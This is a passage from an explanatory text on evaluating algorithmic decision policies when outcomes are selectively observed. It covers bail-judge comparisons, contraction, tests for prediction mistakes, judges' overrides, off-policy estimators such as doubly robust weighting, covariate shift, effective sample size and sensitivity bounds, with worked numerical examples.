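- They looked only at people who had been through an interview. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to get hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with hiring.
- They reweighted the interviewed applicants to represent everyone an algorithm would have chosen. This produced the hiring rates in the table. It assumes selection on recorded features, which is plausible here because recruiters never met applicants and saw little more than the researchers did. They did see some details that the data left out, such as the exact university.
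- They used the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters weren't drawing on useful hidden information. Among borderline applicants, those to whom the exploring algorithm gave high scores had better outcomes.

The agreement between the three methods makes the comparison with recruiters fairly convincing. The study is a weaker test of exploration itself, because both algorithms could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed. The exploring algorithm therefore got no data on the kinds of people recruiters always rejected. "Hired" also means that the company's interviewers approved, so any bias in the interviews remains in the label.

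### Who pays for exploration

An exploratory interview takes staff time and perhaps a day of the candidate's time, and it may take a place from someone with a higher estimate. In lending, the consequences of exploring are more serious. In an earlier example, the loan officer refused 450 applicants, of whom 36.7% would have defaulted. If the lender gave loans to 100 of them at random, it would lose about £13,000, and about 37 people would default and could be left with debt and damaged credit records. About 63 others would get loans that they could repay and would otherwise have been denied.

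Refusing to explore also harms people, such as the 90% of applicants whom a lender permanently rejects because it has no record of their repaying. But exploration exposes some people to risk mainly so that the organisation can make better decisions about others. Valdrighi and colleagues call the harm from using inferior models to gather data a "social cost" and leave it to future research. In medicine, exploration may also harm a third person. If a hospital gives its only available ECMO machine to a patient with a predicted 9% chance of survival, it may learn that the prediction was too low, but another patient may have to go without.

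## When the system and past decision-makers disagree, who is right?

Suppose a judge releases a defendant whom a learned policy would detain. The judge may have underestimated the risk that the defendant will miss court. But the judge may also have known something that the record omits, such as a relative's promise to bring the defendant to the hearing, or may have accepted the risk because the defendant would lose a job if jailed. The policy's recommendation is an improvement only if the judge misjudged the risk.

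Bail decisions in New York are useful for testing these explanations because state law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their "predicted judge", described earlier, copied judges' decisions. Their main model was instead trained on whether released defendants appeared in court, and it predicted failure to appear from the current charge, criminal record and age.

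Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, compared with 15% of all released defendants. So the judges hadn't used any information the model lacked to pick out a safe group. But they may have known the risk and released these defendants anyway, because they considered jail too harmful to be justified by even a 56% chance of missing court.

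### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who differ in leniency to find out whether judges misjudged risk or set a high bar for detention. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same weekday should see similar defendants.

The researchers divided judges into fifths by how many defendants they released, compared with other judges in the same place and period. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer.

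If judges ranked defendants correctly by risk and differed only in how much risk they accepted, a stricter judge would detain everyone a lenient judge detains, plus the riskiest of the people the lenient judge releases. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of these extra detentions could have come from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only about a third did.

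A high bar for detention can't explain this pattern, because a judge who tolerates a high risk should not detain someone who poses a lower one. Hidden information still could explain it if, for example, the extra people whom strict judges detained had good records but seemed unreliable in court.

### Contraction, step by step

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the predicted judge by contraction, the method from *The Selective Labels Problem*. They used the same steps to test whether strict judges' choices led to better results than the main model's:

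1. Take the cases of the most lenient judges, and leave in jail everyone they detained.
2. Rank the defendants they released by predicted risk.
3. Detain people from the top of this list until the detention rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Count how many of the remaining defendants missed court.
5. Compare this number with the stricter judges' actual results on similar cases.

For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss court. Suppose also that 6 of the 10 people the model ranks as riskiest among those the lenient judge released missed court. Detaining those 10 would have left 80 people free and 12 failures to appear, so the model would have chosen better than the strict judge.

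The researcher never has to guess how someone in jail would have behaved if released, because she only adds detentions, and someone in jail can't fail to appear.

The table shows the results for New York. All changes are relative to the most lenient fifth of judges.

| Judges | Extra detentions (percentage points) | Fall in failures to appear, judges' choices | Fall with as many detentions, model's choices | Extra detentions the model needs to match the judges |
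|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

The judges did better than they would have by detaining extra people at random, so they had some ability to recognise risk. But the model could have achieved the same results with about half as many extra detentions. If strict judges had useful hidden information, it wasn't enough to make up for their mistakes.

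Contraction can only make lenient judges stricter. It can support a system that warns a judge who is about to release a very risky defendant, but it can't show which jailed defendants would have been safe to release.

### Which results depend on unseen outcomes

The study's best-known estimates come from a different simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and decides whom to release. If it released 73.6% of them, the same share as the judges, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

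This policy would release some defendants whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If the judges made good use of information missing from the records, this assumption would make the jailed defendants look safer than they are, as with the loan officer's reassuring sign.

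The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with harsher assumptions. In the harshest version, they trusted the model's risk estimates only for as many people at each risk level as the most lenient judges would release, and assumed that everyone else the model released would miss court. They report that failures to appear would still fall by 14.4%, or the number of people in jail by 18.5%. However, the rates listed beside those percentages imply reductions of only about 7.5% and 11%. The model still does better than the judges by either set of figures, but much of the estimated gain depends on outcomes that nobody observed.

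Of the two headline estimates, the one for jailing fewer people is more exposed to this problem because it depends more heavily on guesses about those who would go free. When the release rate stays the same, most of the gain comes from jailing risky people whom the judges released, and their outcomes are known. Both estimates also assume that judges would always follow the model.

### A test that allows for judges' preferences

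Contraction treats every failure to appear as equally bad, but a judge might reasonably accept more risk from a 19-year-old than from a 40-year-old. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) argues that comparing a model with many judges at once requires the judges to have the same preferences and the same kind of private information. He instead tests one judge at a time, checking whether any preferences and private information could justify the judge's decisions, given accurate beliefs about risk. If none could, the judge is making what he calls *systematic prediction mistakes*.

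Suppose two groups of defendants have the same race and age, but one has a much worse record of missing court. In the group with the better record, a lenient judge releases 95 of every 100 defendants, and 5 of those 95 miss court. Even if all 5 detained defendants would also have missed court, the total for this group would be only 10 in 100.

A strict judge sees similar defendants, releases 80 of every 100, and 4 miss court. At most 6 of the 20 people this judge detained would therefore have missed court, or 30%. In general, the upper limit for the strict judge's detained defendants is

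(d_L + f_L − f_S) / d_S = (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.04) / 0.20 = 30%

Here d is the share of the group that a judge detains, f is the share that is released and then misses court, and L and S stand for the lenient and strict judges.

Now suppose that 45% of the people the strict judge released from the group with the worse record missed court. The judge must have released some people with a risk of at least 45% while detaining others with a risk of at most 30%. Private information can't justify this, because both figures are for the people the judge chose after using that information. A preference for leniency towards some ages or races can't justify it either, because the two groups don't differ in age or race. The judge could have reduced failures to appear by detaining some of the higher-risk people and releasing the same number of lower-risk people instead.

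A judge passes the test if, within every set of defendants who share the traits that may affect the judge's preferences,

highest failure rate in any group of released defendants ≤ lowest upper limit for any group of detained defendants

The test needs two assumptions. Some recorded traits, such as past failures to appear, must affect only the judge's estimate of risk, not how much the judge minds jailing someone. There must also be a limit on how risky detained defendants could be, which here comes from the near-random assignment of judges. Rambachan proves that without either assumption, almost any pattern of decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions.

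A failed test could therefore mean that the assumption about preferences is wrong. For example, a defendant who cares for a young child may be more likely to miss court, and a judge may be more reluctant to jail that person. If the record doesn't mention the child, the judge's deliberate choice to release the defendant could look like a mistake.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had decided 243,118 between them. The share of judges who failed depended on which traits could affect their preferences:

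| Traits that may affect preferences | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for testing many judges at once. The journal version, Rambachan (2024), reports the lowest figure as its main result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be higher, because the test can miss some mistakes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the model outperformed each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, but that result relied on filling in unseen outcomes and on treating failure to appear as the judges' only concern.

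The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their largest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest 20% of predicted risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at the middle 60%, every judge passed.

A judge's mistakes on some cases are not enough reason to automate the others. Rambachan simulated having an algorithm replace the judges who failed the test, and measured the results by their worst plausible value to society. When the algorithm decided only the cases of the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants, the results were never worse than those of the judges' own decisions, and were up to 20% better. When it decided every case, the results were up to 25% worse under some assumptions about the harm of unnecessary detention.

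### Judges who override an algorithm

Many courts now give judges a recommendation and let them depart from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares the results of each judge in a large mid-Atlantic US city with what the algorithm would have achieved alone at the same release rate. Matching the release rate removes differences in leniency from the comparison. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people will do exactly as well as an algorithm with a more lenient cut-off, so a judge who does worse must be choosing the wrong people to release.

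The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how often those defendants would have committed misconduct. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%. Extending a straight line through these points suggests 12% for a judge who released everyone below the cut-off. The researchers did this for many cut-offs, and got similar results when they fitted the line in other ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants.

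On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm alone, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The other 10% outperformed the algorithm and also made fairer decisions. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records, so the difference seems to come from information outside the record. To check this, the researchers trained a model to copy each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The 10% did better than the model trained on their decisions, which suggests that they used valid private information. Their colleagues did worse than their own model, like the New York judges in the earlier comparison.

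The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the best judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

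A court couldn't easily identify the best judges in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A ban on overrides would prevent these judges from using their knowledge, but unlimited discretion would keep most of their colleagues' mistakes. A court would need to measure each judge's results before it could set different rules for different judges.

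Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They cite another in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

### Did the judges have other aims?

A model can reduce missed court dates and still make decisions worse if judges were also trying to achieve something else. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted payoff bias*. For example, judges might have detained people who were likely to appear in court but seemed dangerous.

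In the simulation where the model ranks everyone, re-arrests fell by 11% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, even though the model had learned only to predict failure to appear. Black defendants' share of the jail population rose from 57.3% to 59.8%. Requiring the model to keep the judges' racial mix removed this increase, and the reduction in failures to appear barely changed, from 24.7% to 24.6%. Concern for safety or racial balance therefore doesn't seem to explain the judges' choices, although these figures also depend on outcomes that were not observed.

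Rambachan and Ludwig found that at least 20% of judges still failed their test when it allowed judges to weigh missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society.

None of this covers aims that nobody recorded, such as protecting a defendant's job or family. Kleinberg and colleagues point to a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions agreed with the guidelines more often than the other judges' decisions did. They argue that judges who had already weighed everything correctly would have ignored the advice. But judges may also follow official guidelines because they feel obliged to, so this is fairly weak evidence.

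The problem is worse where the law lets decision-makers pursue more aims. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing. Judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse when they sentence, so a model that predicts reoffending better than they do would not necessarily choose better sentences.

### Was the assignment of judges really random?

If strict judges received riskier defendants, comparing them with lenient judges would make the strict judges look worse than they are. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether defendants' predicted risk varied with the leniency of their judge more than it would by chance. They reshuffled the judges' leniency groups 1,000 times within each combination of place and period, and found no sign of a systematic difference. The check covers only recorded traits, but if judges received different kinds of defendants, those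 traits would probably differ too.

Rambachan and Ludwig also ran their test without relying on random assignment. Instead, they assumed a limit on how many times riskier detained defendants were than released defendants with similar files. A large share of judges still failed the test under a range of limits.

### Is leniency a single scale?

Many studies that compare judges assume that a stricter judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge would, a condition called *monotonicity*. A weaker version requires only that each person's chance of detention tends to rise with the judge's overall detention rate. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) shows that even the weaker version can fail if judges differ more in skill than in strictness.

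Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants would miss court. A careful judge makes the wrong decision for 10% of the defendants who would miss court and 10% of those who would appear. A careless judge makes the wrong decision for 30% of each group.

| Judge | Detained, would miss court | Detained, would appear | Total detained | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 | 8 | 26 | 2 |
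| Careless | 14 | 24 | 38 | 6 |

The careless judge looks stricter but detains fewer of the people who would miss court. Mungan notes that such failures are hard to detect because each defendant usually sees only one judge. Where several judges vote on the same case, one study estimated that 4% to 11% of cases may break even the weaker condition. Radiologists are a clearer example, since those who wrongly diagnose pneumonia more often also miss it more often.

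Contraction doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same way, but differences in skill can still make its results misleading. In the example, it would start with the 74 people whom the careful judge released, only 2 of whom missed court. A useless model could detain 12 of them at random and still have fewer failures than the careless judge, who had 6, because of the careful judge's decisions rather than its own.

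Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict what people released by stricter judges would do. The predictions were about right. They would have been too low if the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden risks. Unlike in the example, detaining extra people at random also did worse than the stricter judges' choices.

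Rambachan's limits don't require monotonicity either, because they depend only on how many people each judge released and how many of those missed court. Angelova and colleagues also avoid the assumption, but they must assume that their estimates hold beyond the release rates they observed.

### How to classify a disagreement

The outcome of one case can't show who was right, because a defendant with a 10% risk of missing court will sometimes miss it. An organisation should instead examine a type of case where the policy and the decision-makers often disagree, such as defendants with several missed court dates whom judges release.

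1. **List the legitimate aims.** Compare the policy with the decision-makers on every outcome they were entitled to consider. If the policy does better on the outcome it learned to predict but worse on another, classify the disagreement as *aims mismatched*. The organisation then has to decide how much each aim matters, which more data can't do for it.
2. **Compare results at the same rate of release or approval.** Use known outcomes where possible, and decision-makers who receive similar cases. If the answer depends on unseen outcomes and reasonable assumptions about them could reverse it, leave the disagreement unclassified until better evidence is available.
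3. **Add a model of the people's decisions.** Train it on the same recorded features as the policy, and compare its results with those of the policy and the people.

| Result of the comparison | Classification |
|---|---|
| The people do better than both the policy and the model of their decisions | *Information lost*: they know something useful that the record omits |
| The policy and the model of the people's decisions do about equally well, and better than the people | *Noise removed*: the people are right on average but inconsistent |
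| The policy does better than both the people and the model of their decisions | *Error* by the people, who consistently misread the recorded facts |
| The model of the people's decisions does better than the policy | *Error* by the policy, which makes worse use of the same facts |

A system and past decision-makers can disagree for more than one reason. In New York, the predicted judge achieved part of the main model's gain, and removing noise can explain that part. The rest of the gain suggests that judges consistently gave some recorded facts the wrong weight.

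## How can a policy be evaluated on past cases before it is used?

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform, using cases that people or an older policy decided. The records show the result of the action taken in each case, but not of the alternatives. Contraction avoids this problem by only adding detentions to a lenient judge's decisions, but most new policies also take other actions that past decision-makers didn't.

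### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

Suppose a lender wants to know how much it would earn per applicant if it offered everyone a small loan. Of its last 1,000 applicants, 500 had a steady income and 500 had an irregular one. It gave small loans to 100 of the applicants with a steady income, earning £80 on each, and to 400 of those with an irregular income, earning £30 on each. Everyone else got a large loan.

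The 500 small loans earned £40 on average, but this is too low an estimate for the new policy because most of them went to people with irregular incomes. If the lender chose at random within each group, the new policy would earn £55 on average, halfway between £80 and £30.

*Outcome modelling*, also known as the direct method, fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward from action a for an applicant with features x. It then averages the predictions for the actions that the new policy π would choose:

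V(model) = (1/n) Σ r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

*Inverse-probability weighting* uses only the cases in which the old decision matches the new policy's choice. It divides each reward by p, the probability that the old policy would take that action:

V(weighting) = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] × rᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The term 1[…] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the example, each small loan to someone with a steady income counts as 5 loans (1/0.2) and each of the others as 1.25 (1/0.8). This gives (100 × 5 × £80 + 400 × 1.25 × £30) / 1,000 = £55.

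The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted cases to correct them:

V(doubly robust) = (1/n) Σ { r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] × (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) }

Suppose the model predicts £60 instead of £80 for people with steady incomes, or the evaluator puts their chance of a small loan at 25% instead of 20%. The true value is £55, and the estimates are as follows.

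| | Model wrong | Probability wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome modelling | £45 | £55 | £45 |
| Weighting | £55 | £47 | £47 |
| Doubly robust | £55 | £55 | £53 |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive the bias of each estimator. For the doubly robust one it is

bias = E[Δ × δ]

where Δ is the model's error and δ is 1 − p/p̂, with p̂ the estimated probability. Here Δ is −£20 and δ is 0.2 for half of the applicants, so the bias is −£2. The two errors multiply, so the result is accurate if either of them is close to zero.

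### When each estimator fails

Outcome modelling fails when the model wrongly predicts the results of actions that the new policy would choose. This is likely if the old policy rarely took those actions, because the model then learned mostly from cases where it took others. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) adds that an evaluator can't easily tell from the data how wrong the model is.

Weighting requires overlap, so it fails if the old policy never took an action that the new policy would take. If the old policy took the action rarely, the estimate depends on a few cases with large weights. One part of the variance grows in proportion to (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the old policy took the action. This ratio is 4 when p is 20% and 99 when p is 1%. Weighting also requires the correct probabilities, which an automated system may have stored but a human decision-maker won't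 have.

The doubly robust estimator reduces that part of the variance because it weights the model's errors instead of whole rewards. If the probabilities are right and the model is off by £20 on rewards of £80, this part is a sixteenth as large. But the estimator can still do badly if both the probabilities and the model are wrong. If the evaluator had estimated the 20% chance as 5%, the doubly robust estimate would have been £85, which is further from the truth than the model's £45.

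Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine standard classification datasets. For each case, they chose one answer at random and revealed only its result. Outcome modelling had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighted ones. The test suited the two methods that use weights, because the researchers had set the probability of choosing each answer and so knew it exactly.

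All three methods also assume that past decisions depended only on recorded features, so none of them corrects for a lender that gave small loans to people who seemed careful in person.

### When the cases also change

An evaluator can use the same methods to estimate a prediction model's error rate. Suppose one hospital develops a model and a second hospital wants to use it. At the first hospital (the source population), half of the cases are easy and half are hard. Doctors there ordered the test that reveals the outcome for 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. At the second hospital (the target population), 70% of cases are hard.

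| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Source cases | 500 | 500 |
| Source cases with a known outcome | 400 | 100 |
| Model's errors on those cases | 40 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Share of target cases | 30% | 70% |

The model will be wrong in 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24% of target cases. To estimate this from the labelled source cases, the evaluator weights each case by the product of two factors. The first is one divided by the chance that a case of its type is labelled, which is 1/0.8 for the first type and 1/0.2 for the second. The second factor is the type's share of the target population divided by its share of the source population, which is 0.3/0.5 for the first type and 0.7/0.5 for the second.

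| Correction | Weight, easy case | Weight, hard case | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Selection only | 1.25 | 5 | 20% |
| Changed mix only | 0.6 | 1.4 | 17% |
| Both | 0.75 | 7 | 24% |

Correcting only one problem helps here because both leave hard cases underrepresented, but it doesn't always help. If 80% of target cases were easy, the uncorrected estimate of 14% would happen to be right, and correcting only for selection would make it worse.

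With two types of case, the evaluator could average the 10% and 30% error rates, weighted by the target proportions. Real records have too many combinations of features for that, so the evaluator has to model the error rate, and the model may be wrong.

### Making both corrections at once

Ulichney and Coston developed a doubly robust estimator for this problem. It needs the features of target cases but none of their outcomes. Let L be the prediction model's loss on a case, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let μ(X) be the estimated average loss for cases with features X. If n_T and n_S are the numbers of target and source cases, the estimate is

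(1/n_T) Σ μ(Xᵢ) over target cases + (1/n_S) Σ w(Xᵢ) × (Lᵢ − μ(Xᵢ)) over labelled source cases

w(X) = [P(X in target) / P(X in source)] / P(label | X, source)

Suppose the evaluator's loss model is poor and predicts a 20% error rate for every case. The first sum is then 20%. The second is (400 × 0.75 × −10 + 100 × 7 × 10) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points, so the total is 24%, the correct error rate.

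The evaluator fits μ and the weights on different cases from those used in the sums. As in the lending example, the remaining bias depends on products of errors in μ and errors in the weights. The evaluator can therefore use flexible machine-learning models and still calculate valid confidence intervals in large samples, provided the models' errors shrink fast enough as the data grow.

The method relies on four assumptions.

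| Assumption | Meaning | Can the evaluator check it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on recorded features | Among source cases with the same features, labelled and unlabelled cases have the same outcomes on average | Not directly, because the unlabelled outcomes are missing |
| Covariate shift | Cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations | Not directly, because there are no target outcomes yet |
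| Positivity | Every kind of source case had some chance of a label | Partly, by looking for kinds of case with few or no labels |
| Bounded ratio | No kind of case is enormously more common in the target population than in the source | Partly, by comparing the recorded features |

Positivity and the bounded ratio together provide overlap.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained models at one hospital with typical demographics and estimated their error at three others. One had younger patients and more African American patients, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients.

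In the first experiment, the patients' features were real but the researchers simulated the outcomes and the labelling, so they knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label. The joint estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its advantage in typical error, which also includes random variation, was less consistent. Correcting only for covariate shift worked about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for selection worked about as well at another. The results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

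The second experiment used real blood-test results, such as signs of heart damage, which were available only if a doctor had ordered the test. For a marker of cardiac stress, correcting only for selection gave a significantly lower error estimate than the joint estimator at two of the three hospitals. The true error is unknown, so the experiment shows that the choice of method affects the estimate, but it can't show which estimate is right.

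The researchers also deliberately violated each assumption in simulated data. Every method became increasingly biased when a hidden variable affected both labelling and outcomes, or when the link between features and outcomes changed. The joint estimator handled weak overlap better. It remained unbiased when the researchers removed all labels from one extreme of the source population, but that doesn't show it would remain unbiased without labels for a common kind of case.

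### How much evidence the weights leave

In the hospital example, each labelled hard case has a weight of 7, so a few unusual cases could change the result. The *effective sample size* measures how much precision this costs. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends it as a routine check and gives the formula

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 400 weights of 0.75 and 100 weights of 7, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (400 × 0.5625 + 100 × 49), or about 195. The 500 labelled cases therefore give about as much information as 195 equally weighted ones. If doctors had tested only 2% of hard cases, there would be 10 labelled hard cases, each with a weight of 70, and the effective sample size of the 410 labelled cases would be about 20.

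*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses this measure alongside the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The effective share of the sample is 1/(1 + CV²), so the CV of 1.25 in the original example gives a share of 39%.

Neither measure detects a complete lack of overlap. If doctors had tested no hard cases, the 400 easy ones would all have the same weight, and the effective sample size would be 400, the highest possible. The evaluator should therefore first check that each common kind of target case has labelled counterparts. Checking the total weight also helps, because it should be close to the number of source cases. Here it would be 300 instead of 1,000, because the labelled cases represent only 30% of the target population.

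The problem is much worse for a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that if the new policy picks a single action in each situation, weighting discards every patient whose treatment differed from the policy's choice at any step. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of 12 steps, about 1 patient in 4,096 remains.

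*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports that even two steps can leave too small an effective sample. The study evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, and its records of 44,894 Korean patients gave an effective sample size of only 94. Rhee therefore relied on *fitted Q-evaluation*, a form of outcome modelling for sequences, in which a separate model estimates the future rewards of a fixed policy. The value estimates from the policies' own training were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation, so an evaluator should not use them as evidence.

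Fitted Q-evaluation still can't correct a misleading reward. Rhee's first estimate favoured the learned policy over doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048), on a scale where 1 is the full range of a disability score. Penalising early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But disability after three months depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcome expected from each patient's initial condition, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction probably also removed about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain a fall of three quarters.

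A long series of decisions can also weaken a doubly robust estimate. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, built a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a second model, trained on patient outcomes, chooses among them. They estimated its value at 0.214 above that of doctors' decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. They warn that when weights multiply over a patient's stay, a few patients can carry most of the total weight. The correction in a doubly robust estimate then rests on those few patients and can do little to fix errors in the outcome model. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave a positive result, but it too models outcomes and could share the same errors.

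### Bounds when hidden information may matter

An estimate with a large effective sample size can still be biased by hidden information. In the earlier example, the officer approved 550 of 1,000 applicants with identical files. Those loans would all have the same weight, but their default rate of 15.5% would still be far below the true rate of 25%.

Instead of assuming that refused applicants are like approved ones, an evaluator can limit how different they may be. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the default rate for all applicants with a given file as

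P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × δ(X)

where δ(X) is the default rate of refused applicants minus that of approved ones. The evaluator chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ, and the formula turns them into limits on the overall rate.

One option is to assume that refused applicants are between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as approved ones. With Γ = 2, this puts the overall default rate in the example between 15.5% and 22.4%, below the true rate of 25%. With Γ = 2.5, the range is 15.5% to 25.9%, which includes the true rate.

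The limits can also come from data. If the lender has several officers who see similar applicants, it can use the range from comparing strict and lenient officers. It can also use a proxy, such as whether refused applicants defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. Suppose the proxy matches the loan outcome for 90% of approved applicants, and the evaluator assumes the same match rate for refused applicants. If 5% of refused applicants defaulted on a card, between 5% and 15% of them would have defaulted on the loan.

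To find limits for a model's accuracy, the evaluator works out which missing outcomes would make its error largest. If the model predicts a default risk of s, its squared error is s² for someone who repays and (1 − s)² for someone who defaults. A default gives the larger error when s is below 50%, so the worst case uses the highest default rate allowed for those predictions and the lowest for predictions above 50%.

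Rambachan and colleagues applied this method to 372,346 personal-loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third led to a loan. In the other cases, the bank refused the application or the applicant declined its offer. The bank couldn't see some things about applicants, such as whether they had a better offer elsewhere.

A credit score trained on funded loans had an average squared error of 0.143, assuming no hidden information. If people without a loan were up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers, the error could range from 0.138 to 0.182. If they were up to 1.5 times as likely, the AUC could range from 0.575 to 0.705, so the model could be poor or moderately useful.

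A comparison between groups can hold even when the individual figures are uncertain. Assuming no hidden information, the score's squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others. The ranges for the two groups start to overlap only at a factor of 1.69. This is the *breakdown value*, the smallest amount of hidden selection that could overturn the conclusion that the score is less accurate for lower-income applicants. The bank's loan data can't show whether the real factor is above or below 1.69, but people who know how applicants choose between lenders may be able to judge.

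The result also depended on the measure of accuracy. Even with no hidden information, the AUC was about the same for both income groups (0.616 and 0.603), so there was no disparity to overturn.

A high breakdown value is reassuring only about the kind of error it covers. Rhee calculated a related measure, the E-value, for the gain of 0.0101 and found that a hidden factor would have needed to multiply both the chance of treatment and the risk of a bad outcome by approximately 18 to explain the gain away. The gain mostly disappeared anyway because of a problem in the reward, which the E-value does not cover.

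### Could another policy be both fairer and more accurate?

A regulator may want to know whether a lender could replace its policy with one that is less discriminatory and no less accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study this question for two groups. A policy is on the *fairness–accuracy frontier* if no alternative improves accuracy for either group, or fairness between them, without worsening another of these measures.

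The paper's main result for missing outcomes uses the error rate to measure accuracy and the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions to measure unfairness. That gap depends only on the decisions, so the missing outcomes affect only accuracy.

One method fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that the existing policy was right every time, which is the assumption most favourable to that policy. If an alternative policy still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

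Suppose the policy predicts default for 100 applicants with identical files. Loan officers lent to 70 of them, and 60 repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, the policy is wrong about 60 people, and predicting repayment would be wrong about only 40. If the officers had lent to only 40 people, of whom 35 repaid, the policy would be wrong about at least 35 people, and predicting repayment could be wrong about as many as 65. The evaluator then couldn't tell which prediction is better.

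Changing the prediction for a file is therefore guaranteed to improve the policy only if the policy is known to be wrong about more than half the people with that file. This standard is hard to meet for a lender that funds a third of its applications.

Liu and colleagues show how to construct a single rule with the largest guaranteed gain when some alternative passes this test for both groups without widening the gap between them. If no alternative passes, the existing policy could be on the frontier, but the test doesn't prove it.

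If selection depended only on recorded features and there is enough overlap, the evaluator can estimate the frontier itself by weighting. Liu and colleagues warn that this may fail if decision-makers used "soft information", such as interviews or unrecorded history. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and they are still developing software, applications to real data and a statistical test for the version that allows hidden information.

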